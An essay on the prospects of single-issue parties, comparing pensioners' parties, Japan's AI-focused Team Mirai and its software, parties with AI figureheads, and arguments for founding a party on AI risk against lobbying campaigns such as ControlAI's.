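Unlike the Party for the Animals, Slovenia's pensioners' party, DeSUS, held seats that governments needed. It entered parliament on its own in 1996 and sat in most governments, of the left and the right, until 2020. After the 2008 election, its three coalition partners held 43 of the 90 seats, three short of a majority, and DeSUS held seven. With 7.5% of the vote, it could therefore bring down the government, and it regularly made pensions a condition of its support.

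DeSUS used that power in 2011, when the government wanted people to work longer before they retired. It left the coalition, and the prime minister lost his majority. Trade unions had forced a referendum on the pension law, and 72% voted against it, so the unions and the voters, rather than DeSUS, stopped the reform. DeSUS joined the next government, which passed a milder reform in 2012. The party reached its best result, 10.2%, in 2014. After a change of leader and a quarrel over whether to leave the government in 2020, it fell below 1% in 2022 and lost all its seats.

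The Dutch equivalents have achieved little with their seats. Two parties for older people together won seven seats in 1994, after the Christian Democrats had proposed freezing the state pension and, as Otjes records, the cabinet had come into conflict with pensioners' organisations. Both were out of parliament four years later. A successor, 50PLUS, won two seats in 2012. Its leader, Henk Krol, resigned the next year after a newspaper reported that he had failed to pay pension contributions for his former employees. The parliamentary group split in 2014. Krol came back, the party won four seats in 2017, and he left in 2020 to start another party. 50PLUS won one seat in 2021, and the member who held it left the party within two months. It won no seats in 2023 and two in 2025.

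No Dutch coalition has needed 50PLUS the way Slovenian ones needed DeSUS, because Dutch governments have many possible partners. The larger parties also compete hard for older voters, who are numerous and turn out reliably, so 50PLUS had no neglected issue to raise in parliament.

### When a pressure group did better

*Contagion From Abroad* (van de Wardt, Pilet and colleagues, 2023) follows Cox in setting out four options for a group that wants something from politics. It can lobby, get its people nominated by an established party, found a party that it expects to win seats, or found one simply to state its case. The Anti-Saloon League lobbied and got many of its people nominated by established parties, and several conditions helped it.

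One was that American legislators could vote against their party, so it was worth winning them over individually. In the Netherlands, members usually vote with their party and seats depend on national lists, so a group gains little by endorsing an individual member. The League also asked politicians a yes-or-no question, and neither party had made the answer part of its identity. Once one party adopts a cause, a group that backs sympathetic politicians in both parties eventually has none left to back in the other. Democrats may already be adopting opposition to data centres in this way. Finally, the League had supporters who would switch parties over alcohol, and churches in every town that told them when to do so. Most of the Republicans who opposed data centres in 2026 did not switch parties.

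British campaigners for a referendum met some of these conditions. In April 2012 a cross-party group, the People's Pledge, organised its own ballot in Thurrock, which the Conservatives had won by 92 votes. Turnout was 30%, and about 90% of voters wanted a national referendum. With so small a majority, the local MP could hardly ignore the result, and the group hadn't taken any votes from her. UKIP was also pressing the same MPs from outside, so it isn't possible to say which did more.

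A party did better than a pressure group where a small share of the vote could win seats and governments needed coalition partners, or where the established parties had stopped responding to campaigners. The Dutch anti-fur campaigners had already tried lobbying before they formed a party.

### How many parties get this far

All these parties succeeded to some degree, so looking only at them makes founding a party seem more promising than it is. Wieringa and Meijers (2020) argue in *New kids on the ballot* that most research on new parties has the same bias, because good data on unsuccessful ones are scarce.

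In the fullest count, van de Wardt and colleagues found 2,191 new parties at national elections in 17 Western European countries between 1961 and 2016. They sorted these by ideology into 74 families, from greens to satirical parties, and half of the families never won a seat. Even in the Netherlands, where two-thirds of one per cent of the vote is enough for a seat, Krouwel and Lucardie's *Waiting in the wings* (2008) found that only 10 of 63 newcomers since 1989 had won one. Three of the ten disappeared after one term, and two joined a government. Opinion polls are little help to founders judging their chances. According to QuirksMode's *New parties and their success* (2012), a blog post about the Netherlands, pollsters had never missed a new party that won seats but had frequently predicted seats for parties that won none.

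New parties that win some support often don't last. Bolleyer, Correa and Katz, in *Genetic Imprints, Party Life Cycles, and Organizational Mortality*, followed 204 new parties in 22 democracies that had won either a seat or 2% of the national vote at least once between 1968 and 2016. By the end, 58 had dissolved and 28 had merged, so 42% were gone. The share that eventually disappears will be higher, since some of the surviving parties were only a few years old. Judging by the 204 and the 2,191, probably fewer than one in ten new parties ever wins a seat or 2%, though this is a rough estimate because the two studies cover different countries and define a new party differently.

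*Perspectives on Political Party Death* (Bolleyer, Ibenskas and Bischoff, 2019) found that, in an earlier dataset of 144 parties, those that died had lasted 13 years on average, or three to four elections. But the study counted a party as alive as long as it nominated candidates for any election, even for a local council. Seventeen of the parties lasted more than five years without ever winning a national seat, so survival is a poor sign of influence.

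How long a party lasts depends heavily on who founded it. Bolleyer and colleagues estimate that, averaged over a party's life, the yearly risk of dissolving was 2.1 percentage points lower for parties that existing organisations such as unions, churches or campaign groups had helped to found. The risk was 1.9 points higher for parties that members of parliament had helped to found. Both differences are large, given that only about 1.7% of the parties dissolved in a typical year (58 dissolutions in 3,486 party-years). Politicians who start a party to advance their careers have little reason to train successors, whereas a union or campaign group keeps supplying members after the founders leave.

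The 2019 study also found that parties with a new ideology had about a 59% lower risk of death. An AI party would not qualify, because the study counted only the first green or new-right party in each country as new. Pirate and animal parties did not qualify either, however new their subject was.

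## Parties already built around AI

An "AI party" can mean a party whose main subject is AI policy, one that uses AI to organise, or one that claims an AI as its leader. Japan's Team Mirai ("future") uses AI to organise and wants Japan to invest heavily in the technology, but its leader is human. Most new parties never win a seat, but Team Mirai won one ten weeks after its founding and eleven more within a year. Its position on sales tax set it apart from its rivals more than anything it said about AI.

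### From fifth place to eleven seats

Takahiro Anno, an engineer and science fiction writer who had co-founded AI companies, stood for governor of Tokyo in July 2024 as an independent. He was 33 and had never held office. He put his manifesto on GitHub, a site where programmers work on shared code, so that anyone could propose changes to it. He finished fifth of 56 candidates. In May 2025 he turned his campaign team into a party, and that July he won its first seat in the upper house.

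| Election | Votes | Share | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo governor, July 2024 | 154,638 | 2.3% | Fifth place |
| Upper house, July 2025, national list | 1,517,890 | 2.6% | 1 of 50 |
| Upper house, July 2025, constituencies | 956,674 | 1.6% | 0 of 75 |
| Lower house, February 2026, regional lists | 3,813,749 | 6.7% | 11 of 176 |
| Lower house, February 2026, constituencies | 156,853 | 0.3% | 0 of 289 |

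The split between list and constituency seats in 2026 comes from Jiji Press' *Table of Seat Tallies in Japan Lower House Election (Final)* (2026). Asia Times gives the party 3.97 million votes, but that total combines the two ballots each voter casts, so it counts some people twice.

The party had aimed for five seats. It ran only 15 candidates, in eight of the eleven list regions, so its share in those regions was higher than its national 6.7%. It also earned two seats that went to other parties because it couldn't fill them. During the campaign it dropped the top name on its list for the Kinki region, around Osaka, after learning that he had worked for an AI company whose executives had been arrested for accounting fraud. The two remaining candidates were also running in constituencies, where they fell short of the 10% they needed to take list seats, according to Asia News Network's *Japan's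 ruling party cedes 14 Lower House seats to other parties*.

Because all eleven of its seats came from the lists, Team Mirai holds only about 2.4% of the whole chamber.

### Engineers with a subsidy

The 2025 seat mattered mainly because it brought public funding. According to *Team Mirai and Democracy*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, the party received about $1 million and used it to hire engineers. After the 2026 election the funding rose to about $5 million. The German Greens also relied on public funding to survive their early defeats.

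The engineers' best-known product is the AI Interviewer. A voter picks a subject, and the software explains it, asks about the voter's own experience and sometimes argues back. It shows how closely the voter's opinion matches the party's programme, and the voter can later check whether the party has adopted their suggestion. Another app, Action Board, gives volunteers tasks and turns them into a game. Schneier and Sanders report that people have used the interviewer for about 8,000 hours since 2025, and that volunteers completed about 100,000 actions a day on Action Board before the 2026 election.

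These numbers are smaller than they look. If a typical interview took fifteen minutes, 8,000 hours would be 32,000 interviews, fewer than one for every hundred people who voted for the party. The party had only about 2,600 members, so 100,000 actions a day would be about 38 per member. Either many non-members were helping, or most of the actions were very small, such as sharing a post.

It is also doubtful that the public's suggestions shaped the programme. In the governor's race, Anno received 104 proposed changes on GitHub and accepted 85. In the upper house campaign, the party received 8,559 proposals through its AI tool and put 192 directly into the manifesto, according to *Team MIRAI 2025 Various Data*, a set of notes on the campaign. The acceptance rate fell from 82% to about 2%. That was probably unavoidable, since nobody can write a coherent programme out of 8,000 suggestions, and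 many would have repeated one another. But a person who talks to the AI is now much less likely to change the programme. The people who use such a tool are also not representative of the country. For the 2026 election, the party collected more than 6,000 suggestions but kept its existing position on the biggest issue.

Team Mirai publishes its code, so other parties can use its software. Anno calls it a "utility party", meaning that it supplies tools to everyone in politics, as a water company supplies a town. Its tools include Gikai, which summarises bills in plain Japanese, and Marumie, which shows where political money comes from and where it goes.

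### Why people voted for it

The big issue in February 2026 was Japan's consumption tax, a sales tax of 10% on most goods and 8% on food. Prices had been rising, and nearly every party promised to cut or abolish the tax. Team Mirai wanted to keep it and instead offered lower social insurance premiums and income tax cuts for parents. In Jiji Press' *2026 POLLS* (2026), Anno defended these priorities as a way to ease the burden on future generations.

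There was an audience for this that no other party was serving. Jiji Press' *25 Pct of Japanese Oppose Consumption Tax Cut* (2026) reports a poll taken just after the election:

| Preferred policy on the consumption tax | Share of public |
|---|---|
| No cut | 24.9% |
| Lower rate on everything | 20.7% |
| Zero rate on food for two years | 18.9% |
| Permanent zero rate on food | 17.4% |
| Abolition | 10.8% |

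People who wanted a consumption tax cut outnumbered those who didn't by more than two to one, but they disagreed about which cut they wanted and had several parties to choose from. Chai and Crabtree (2026), in *The Untold Story of Japan's Election*, argue that opponents of a cut converged on Team Mirai because it was the only party that clearly rejected one. Chai and Crabtree also cite a survey of 50 economists, 88% of whom didn't think a zero rate on food would help the economy.

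Even if all of Team Mirai's voters had opposed a cut, the party would have won only about a quarter of the people who opposed one. Among supporters of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), 26% opposed any cut, and most of them presumably stayed with the LDP.

*Voter Switching and Policy Preferences* (Yamamura and Todo, 2026) provides the best evidence on motives, using an online survey of 14,431 people taken straight after the election. The evidence is indirect because it shows what the party's voters believed, not the reasons they gave for their choice. The paper estimates how different attitudes and characteristics changed the odds of voting for each party rather than not voting. Opposition to a tax cut and education were each about three times as strongly linked to voting for Team Mirai as to voting for the LDP. The coefficient for education was 0.154 per year of schooling, so four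 extra years, roughly a university degree, raised the odds of voting for Team Mirai rather than not voting by about 85%.

Yamamura and Todo suggest that educated people chose the party for long-term policies such as keeping the tax. That can't be the whole explanation, because their model already accounts for people's views on the tax, and education still mattered a great deal. Something else about the party attracted graduates, perhaps the technology, the tone or a leader with a background like theirs. The model has no measure of views on AI, so it can't separate these. The survey also left out people over 70, who are a large share of Japanese voters.

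Team Mirai's tone seems to have helped it. Its 2025 policy manifesto promises not to disparage opponents or stir up division. Blavatnik School of Government's *A confidence vote that reshaped Japanese politics* credits the party's constructive stance as well as its lone opposition to tax cuts, and *Debugging democracy* quotes someone who was tired of politicians who set "us" against "them". In an exit poll reported in Jiji Press' *25 Pct of Nonpartisan Voters Back LDP in Proportional Representation* (2026), Team Mirai won 11.4% of voters who support no particular party, compared with 6.7% of all voters.

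The party did particularly well among urban people in their 40s and 50s, according to exit polls cited in The Star's *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026). Schneier and Sanders associate it with the young, and *Debugging democracy* with younger urban professionals, but the exit polls are better evidence. They also fit the party's programme, since people in their 40s and 50s pay some of the highest social insurance premiums, and an extra one for nursing care from age 40. These voters are more dependable than the students who voted for the Swedish Pirates.

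### A reform party that likes technology

Team Mirai is on the enablement side of Chueri and Törnberg's axis. It wants public investment in AI, robotics and self-driving vehicles, and Anno has said that self-driving vehicles could do the work of about three million people in Japan, which is short of workers. If AI had split Japanese voters into two camps, Team Mirai would be the obvious party for the camp that favors enablement.

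There is little sign of the other camp. The prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, also wants the state to support AI, among other technologies, so a voter who only wanted more AI had no need to leave the LDP. AI also has a modest place in the party's own case to voters. The five policy headings in its 2025 election bulletin are the economy, children, social security, public services and money in politics. AI appears as a way to raise incomes, next to self-driving vehicles, and a voter with no opinion on AI could have agreed with nearly everything on the page.

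Anno attributes his party's gains to voters who want solutions instead of ideological confrontation, according to Asia Times. He also thinks that Japan's "cultural affinity towards AI and technology" could help it show the world a new model of democracy. Chai and Crabtree give reasons to doubt that affinity, including a survey of 30 countries in which Japan came second from bottom in trusting its government to regulate AI responsibly. During the party's rise, critics also asked whether voters' information or the party's policies might fall under foreign influence, because its chatbot, AI Anno, runs on Claude, an American model. After the party published the code, people found a list of forbidden words that stopped the chatbot from answering in detail on some controversial subjects. Critics took this as evidence that the party had no clear positions on them.

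Team Mirai is best understood as a reform party for educated people who don't feel at home in other parties. It was what Hobolt and de Vries call an issue entrepreneur, a party that takes up an issue others neglect, and its issue was fiscal caution. Its outlook and voters resemble those of earlier parties that promised competent government and an end to old quarrels. Critics cited by Chai and Crabtree similarly say it has repackaged the reform ideas of the 1990s in newer language.

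The party falls well short of the three-part test for a cleavage. Its social base is educated voters, whom other parties also compete for, and its organisation is thin. With 2,600 members and 3.8 million list votes, it had about one member for every 1,500 voters, compared with one for every 35 in the German Greens. Apps can make up for some of this shortage of members during a campaign, but they help less between elections, when parties need people who know one another to keep local branches going.

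### Since the election

The LDP won 316 of the 465 seats in February, more than two-thirds, so it doesn't need Team Mirai's eleven votes. Team Mirai therefore has to persuade the LDP and can't make demands as Slovenia's pensioners' party could. It judges bills one by one. In December 2025, when it had one member of parliament, it voted for a supplementary budget after the LDP agreed to some of its ideas on digital government.

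Team Mirai's clearest achievement so far is an agreement, described by Anno to Schneier and Sanders, that the LDP will start using Gikai and Marumie. If the LDP does publish its finances through Marumie, this would be an unusual success, because secret political funds have repeatedly caused scandals in the party. It would also leave Team Mirai with less to campaign on.

In September 2026 the party replaced its secretary-general, Satoshi Takayama, who had held the post since the founding, with another member of the lower house, Aoi Furukawa. Takayama remains in parliament and now manages the party's business there. The party holds none of the more than 33,000 seats in Japan's prefectural and municipal assemblies. Nationwide local elections are due in April 2027. Anno believes the party can triple its strength at the next election to each house, but the tax that made it distinctive may not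 be the main issue again.

### Software as party leader

Parties that claim an AI as their leader have done far worse. An artists' collective and a technology foundation launched Denmark's Synthetic Party in 2022, with a chatbot called Leader Lars as its figurehead. They trained the chatbot on the programmes of Danish fringe parties since 1970, hoping to speak for people who don't vote. The party needed about 20,000 signatures to stand in that year's general election but had eleven a few weeks before the vote. It works better as an art project about who gets left out of politics, which is partly what its founders intended.

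In Britain's 2024 general election, businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve". An AI version of him would take calls from residents at any hour and turn their ideas into policies, and local volunteers would score them. If elected, Endacott would vote accordingly in parliament. He won 179 votes, or 0.3%, and came last. The idea has something in common with the AI Interviewer, but Endacott offered a way of choosing policies with hardly any programme, and few people vote on that basis.

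Japan's Path to Rebirth won its votes before it turned to AI, so they don't measure demand for an AI leader. Shinji Ishimaru, a former mayor who had come second in the 2024 race for governor of Tokyo, founded the party in January 2025. All 42 of its candidates for the Tokyo assembly lost that June. All ten of its upper house candidates lost in July, though the party won about 520,000 list votes, just under 1%. Ishimaru then left. His successor, Koki Okumura, a doctoral student, announced that an AI would take over as leader and that he would assist it. The AI was to decide matters such as how to divide the party's resources, but would not tell members how to vote.

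The AI Party, a smaller Japanese group founded in 2019 to hand policy to AI, has about 30 members. One of them won a seat on the town assembly of Kosaka in northern Japan in March 2024. The party's "AI Mayor" candidacy came 17th in that summer's Tokyo race, in which Anno came fifth.

The law in all these places requires a person to hold the seat, so a party with an AI leader can at most promise that this person will follow the AI's recommendations. Voters cannot enforce that promise, and whoever writes the AI's instructions can change what it recommends.

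### Whether AI makes parties cheaper

Team Mirai's experience suggests that AI can lower some of the costs of founding a party. With AI, a few engineers could answer tens of thousands of questions about a manifesto, which would once have taken a large staff. In Cox's account of how new parties enter politics, lower costs should lead more people to found parties, even if their chance of winning stays the same.

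Software can't reduce many of the costs, however. Japan requires a deposit of six million yen for each candidate on a lower house list, so 15 candidates tie up as much as 90 million yen, or nearly $600,000. Software also can't provide the deposits needed in Britain or the petition signatures needed in the United States, though it may help a campaign find people who will. Established parties can buy or copy the same tools, as the LDP is doing with Team Mirai's. If campaigning becomes cheaper for everyone, a newcomer gains only to the extent that older parties are slower to change. Cheaper entry could even hurt new parties as a group, since several small ones might split the votes that would have carried one over a threshold.

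In late 2025 the Independent Center, an American group that supports independent candidates, said it had used AI to identify about 40 House districts where an independent might win. The software looked for low turnout, many young voters and little attachment to either party, and it tracked what residents were discussing. The group also planned to use AI to search professional networking sites for possible candidates. It wanted about ten candidates in place by spring 2026 and hoped to win at least half of those races, enough to deny either party a majority in a closely divided House.

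Winning half the districts would have required roughly even odds in each, but hardly any genuine newcomer has entered the House as an independent since Bernie Sanders in 1990. The plan does not appear to have put anyone in the House in November 2026, and the chamber was not closely divided. Dan Osborn, the best-known independent of the year, lost a Senate race in Nebraska that could have been identified without AI.

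Software can find a district where many people dislike both parties, but it can't assure each of them that the others will vote for the independent. Without that assurance, voters tend to abandon a candidate they expect to lose, which Duverger called the psychological effect. Good local polling might help a little if tactical voters saw it and believed it, because they want to know who is in contention. But published polls can just as easily show the independent in third place.

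### No seats for restriction

People have proposed parties founded mainly to restrict AI, but as of 5 December 2026 no such party appears to have won a seat in any national parliament. A tiny one could have registered or won a local council seat without attracting notice, because electoral registers don't sort parties by cause.

This is the reverse of what opinion polls would suggest, partly because people who worry about AI already have other outlets. Americans who opposed data centres could vote against them directly, and left-wing parties in Europe already ask for rules on AI at work. Founders also matter, because the people who can build an AI Interviewer in a few weeks tend to like AI, while those who want to stop it have so far put more effort into pressure groups, protests and super PACs than into parties. Team Mirai's voters don't prove there is demand for a pro-AI party, because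 they voted mainly for its tax policy.

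## The case for and against founding a party on AI risk

Two campaigners have argued that somebody should found a party to make governments control AI. Oliver Kuperman (2025) proposed one in *The Case for An AI Safety Political Party in the US*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. Many LessWrong readers already worry about AI, but they voted the post down. Andrea Venzon, in *We Built Green Parties to protect the Environment*, asks where the AI age's equivalent of the Greens is. Venzon founded Volt Europa, a pan-European party with seats in several national parliaments.

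The case for founding a party on AI risk depends on four claims: that governments must act on AI, that the existing parties won't make them act unprompted, that a new party could either push those parties to act or win office itself, and that it could do so before AI becomes too powerful to control.

### Whether governments will act unprompted

Kuperman argues for government action partly because of competition between companies. A company whose AI speeds up its own research might gain a lead that nobody could close, so any company that slows down for safety risks falling behind. He also objects to leaving the decision to a few executives. He imagines an AI company head with late-stage cancer, who would have a personal reason to hurry and whose staff could do little about it. Governments also have far more money to spend on the problem. By Kuperman's figures, spending $100 billion a year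 on AI safety research would equal less than 15% of the US defence budget, while the National Science Foundation spent about $20 million over 2023 and 2024. Large majorities of voters already want regulation, though that doesn't mean they want to spend $100 billion a year on safety research.

The claim about existing parties is more doubtful. Venzon writes that AI barely appears in election platforms because politicians either don't understand the technology or fear that automated administration would leave them fewer contracts and favours to hand out. That explanation is hard to reconcile with how eagerly governing parties promote AI in public services. *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for*, a guide to the 2024 British election on the political science blog The Loop, found plenty about AI in the manifestos. The Conservatives and Labour both praised its uses in healthcare,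 and only the Liberal Democrats promised to involve citizens in deciding whether and how to adopt it. A more defensible claim would be that parties talk about using AI but seldom about who controls it.

In a 2026 post, Kuperman argues that popular policies stall when no politician fears losing a seat over them. Most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, but federal law still bans it. Since 1999, more Americans have opposed the embargo on Cuba than supported it, but it is still in place. These are good examples of inertia, but they don't show that a party would overcome it. The Libertarian Party has campaigned to legalise drugs for half a century without visible effect on federal law, while marijuana campaigners have won legalisation in many states through ballot measures.

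Some legislators have also acted without pressure from a new party. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Senator Bernie Sanders later told candidates that they had "got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). But a backbencher or an opposition senator can introduce almost any bill. Neither the Trump administration nor the British government supports a ban, so Kuperman is still right about the people who could enact one.

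### What five per cent might buy

Kuperman doesn't expect an AI party to win elections. His main precedents are Ross Perot and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Perot won 19% of the presidential vote in 1992 but carried no state. Kuperman cites research by the political scientists Ronald Rapoport and Walter Stone, who found that Republicans changed their platform to court Perot's voters. Kennedy was polling around 5% in 2024 when he dropped out and endorsed Trump, who later put him in charge of the health department.

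Both men had advantages that an AI party would lack. Perot was a billionaire who paid for his own campaign, and Kennedy had one of the most famous names in American politics. Kennedy's demands also did little to alienate Trump's donors, whereas a party that wanted strict limits on AI would ask a nominee to turn down some of the richest donors in the country.

Kuperman also estimates what a campaign would cost. He calculates that presidential campaigns from 2004 to 2024 spent an average of about $18 million per percentage point of the vote, in 2025 dollars. At that rate, 5% would cost $90 million. At the rate of the Green candidate Jill Stein in 2024, 5% would cost about $20 million, and at the rate of the Libertarian Chase Oliver, 10% would cost $12 million.

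The last figure is much too optimistic. Oliver won about 0.4% of the vote, and many of his voters would have backed any Libertarian. Reaching 10% would mean finding about 24 times as many supporters at the same price per vote, but in Kuperman's own data each point costs more as campaigns grow. No candidate from outside the two main parties has reached 5% since Perot in 1996. Even $90 million, about a quarter more than the AI super PACs spent on the 2026 midterms, may be too low. If the party did reach 5%, federal law would entitle it to public funds at the next presidential election.

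A commenter on Kuperman's 2026 post compared this approach with lobbying. Suppose lobbying gives a 10% chance that whichever main candidate wins will accept a treaty against superintelligence, while a candidate who is certain to sign has a 1% chance of winning and doesn't change the main candidates' views. Lobbying is then ten times as likely to produce a president who will sign. Kuperman could answer that a losing campaign changes the winner's mind, as he thinks Perot's did. In this example, the campaign would have to raise the winner's chance of signing from zero to a little over 9% to match lobbying. The comparison depends on the size of this effect, and nobody has a good estimate of it. Kuperman now backs an effort to draft Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, for president.

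### A party needs a view on schools

Voters who put AI first also care about taxes, schools and healthcare. Kuperman accepts that a party that talked only about AI would look unserious. He proposes a centrist party that spends 10–25% of its time on AI, takes moderate positions on everything else and promises some form of income to people who lose their jobs to automation.

This would make the party more credible but its message less clear. If it won 5%, the larger parties wouldn't know whether they had lost those votes over AI or something else. Team Mirai's voters, for example, seem to have cared more about sales tax than about AI. The centre is also an unlikely place to find people angry about AI, since the politicians most hostile to the industry include Bernie Sanders on the left and Josh Hawley on the right.

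A further problem for a party about AI risk is that the public worries least about extinction, the risk that most concerns the party's founders. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports a 2025 poll in which extinction came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

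Alex McCoy, who works on the left-wing side of the campaign group Humans First, told Transformer that protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would draw the crowds. He thinks these problems all stem from a few unaccountable billionaires having too much power. John Sherman, who runs a group that warns the public about extinction from AI, is willing to campaign on these issues, which he calls "side roads". Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a movement with so many causes would drop extinction risk when it came to writing a law. He also thinks that a badly run popular campaign could damage the safety community's credibility with experts.

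McCoy has the better argument for a protest movement, since legislators can ignore two hundred people, but Leicht's worry is more serious for a party, which has to trade some promises for others. A small party that entered a coalition might get retraining money and a rule on workplace monitoring but have to give up its limit on training the most powerful models. Its voters might well be satisfied with that, and the founders would then have a successful party but no progress on their original aim.

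### When an old party takes the policy

Another objection is that if enough people wanted an AI party, an existing party would adopt its policy and win over its voters. This would be a victory for founders who mainly want the policy. The objection is strongest against people who hope to win office, which Kuperman mostly does not.

The case for a new party must also explain why campaigners shouldn't join an existing one. Kuperman argues that primaries favour candidates who suit a party's most committed members, and that party insiders would resist an organised takeover by AI safety campaigners. He adds that Oliver would have got nowhere as a Republican but became somewhat known as a Libertarian. That recognition isn't worth much, though. After a single primary campaign in Manhattan, Alex Bores lost to a candidate who promised much the same AI regulation, which is as much as most small parties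 can hope for.

### One party for and one against

Until the late 1970s, Americans mostly treated gun control as a question of crime prevention. In 1977, members who saw it as a question of rights took over the National Rifle Association. Views on guns gradually became part of Democratic and Republican identity, and some states now loosen gun laws while others tighten them. Protecting the ozone layer, by contrast, won support from both parties. The damage was easy to measure, manufacturers helped to find substitutes, and in 1988 the US Senate voted 83 to 0 to approve the treaty that phased out the chemicals responsible.

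Many people who work on AI safety want the issue to have support from both parties, as protecting the ozone layer did. They recommend standard safety tests, confidential incident reporting between companies, and briefings for politicians of both parties, and they don't want any one group to own the issue. Seth Herd, commenting on Kuperman's post, said that once one party takes up a cause, the other will want to defeat it, and gave the environment as an example. Kuperman replied that he would rather have one party support AI safety and another oppose it than have both ignore it.

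Whether he is right depends on the policy. If two parties alternated in power and only one supported AI safety, research funding would rise and fall, but several years of it would still produce research. A ban on training more powerful models would work only while its supporters governed, because companies could resume training once the other party took over. A treaty would be even harder for the United States to ratify, because it needs two-thirds of the Senate, and no party has held that many seats since the 1960s. Campaigners for a lasting international ban therefore have more to lose from a partisan fight than campaigners for research funding.

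The reply also assumes that both parties would otherwise ignore AI, which was more plausible in 2025 than it is now. Progressive Democrats have taken up the superintelligence ban, so the subject may become partisan in the United States whether or not anyone founds a party. Kuperman's moderate party might even slow that shift if it drew voters from both sides.

In Britain and Canada the risk looks greater, because campaigners there have cross-party support to lose. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the people who asked the prime minister in September to back a ban included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians. An AI party would have to run candidates against some of them, and they would probably be less willing to sign its founders' letters.

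### Electing the worst candidate

Under plurality rule, a party can also help its worst opponent win. Suppose 100,000 people vote in a district where one main candidate favours strict AI rules and the other opposes them. An AI party then enters and wins 5,000 votes, of which 3,500 come from the candidate who favours the rules, 500 from the opponent and 1,000 from people who would have stayed at home.

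| Candidate | Without the AI party | With the AI party |
|---|---|---|
| Favours AI rules | 51,000 | 47,500 |
| Opposes AI rules | 49,000 | 48,500 |
| AI party | – | 5,000 |

The opponent now wins by 1,000 votes, although 52,500 people voted for candidates who wanted AI rules. The damage depends on where the AI party's voters come from. If the 4,000 voters who switched had come equally from both sides, the first candidate would still have won by 2,000. She loses only if more than 3,000 of them had been her voters.

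Kuperman answers that the new party could pull out of close races and endorse the friendlier candidate in exchange for concessions. He also thinks the danger is smaller while neither main party has a settled position, so the new party should press the Democrats early.

A threat to run works only if the friendlier candidate believes it. If the AI party always withdraws when her opponent is worse, she has no reason to offer it anything. If it runs anyway, it may get her opponent elected, as in the example. The party risks least by running when the two main candidates are equally indifferent to AI. Once one of them starts to agree with the party, it has more to lose by running and should probably become a pressure group.

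### What campaigners do instead

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, tries to persuade legislators one at a time. Samuel Buteau, who leads its work in Canada, describes his method in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, written under the name Ishual (2026). Between July 2025 and November 2026 he briefed more than 135 Canadian legislators for at least half an hour each. More than 40, about one in eleven members of the two houses, now publicly support a statement that Canada should negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* lists Liberal, Conservative and independent members of parliament among the signatories, as well as senators and a member who signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois.

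ControlAI has also testified before four Canadian parliamentary committees, but the government has been less receptive. In June it published a national AI strategy that critics thought was too weak (McLauchlan 2026, *Canada's AI strategy promises to protect citizens*). The digital safety bill that followed would require chatbot companies to act responsibly (Ridder 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). Neither the strategy nor the bill is close to what the 40 signatories asked for.

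The British campaign is older, and lgonza's post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares it with other attempts to win over legislators. The post's two writers disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI. The table shows four of the campaigns.

| Campaign | Legislators who signed | Time taken | Staff working on parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, for binding rules on the most powerful AI | 125 | 16 months | About 3 |
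| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5½ years | 1–2 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 | 3½ years | 10–20 |

ControlAI recruited legislators about as fast as the People's Pledge did, though hardly any of ControlAI's recruits had thought about its subject. The campaigns' signatures are not equivalent. The 412 MPs who backed the Big Ask only had to add their names to a parliamentary motion, and 32 of ControlAI's 125 supporters sit in devolved legislatures, which can't regulate AI for the whole country. The Big Ask, backed by nearly two-thirds of the House of Commons, is the only one of the four campaigns that quickly got the law it wanted.

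Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament who supports ControlAI, introduced a bill in September to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. Stan reports that more than 70 members of the two houses, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government said the bill was not the right approach, and bills of this kind rarely become law without government help. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

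A legislator who signs a statement and then does nothing loses little. A new party is supposed to fix this weakness, and voter pledges try to fix it without one. AI Safety Voter Alliance's *Founding Statement* describes a British scheme with two kinds of pledge. Signers of the stronger pledge promise to vote, or withhold their vote, as the alliance recommends, while signers of the weaker one promise to give its advice substantial weight. The alliance grades candidates from A to F and plans to show how many people have pledged in each constituency. The statement does not include any pledge totals.

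Greenpeace, an established organisation, used 2,500 trained volunteers to collect 223,737 pledges for its Climate Vote campaign in about a year, an average of 344 per constituency. If all 344 switched from one main candidate to the other, the margin would change by 688 votes, and few British seats are that close. To get 4% of the vote, an AI party would need about 1,800 votes in each constituency. Collecting pledges is a cheap way to test whether a party could work, since people who won't sign a pledge are unlikely to vote for a new party. Kuperman suggests a similar test in the United States, where founders could see how hard it is to collect ballot signatures before they spend much.

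Election scorecards require the least from voters. Three days before Australia's May 2025 election, Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) publicised a scorecard on whether parties supported a national AI safety institute and an AI act. The Greens got a tick, and Labor and the Liberal–National coalition got question marks. Labor won and announced an institute in November 2025, but the national AI plan it published the next month did not include the act. The scorecard may have helped a little, though Australia had already committed in principle to an institute at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

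These campaigns back friendly politicians of either party, as the Anti-Saloon League did. They don't yet have the League's bloc of voters who would switch parties over a single issue, and a new party would need those voters even more.

### Whether there is time

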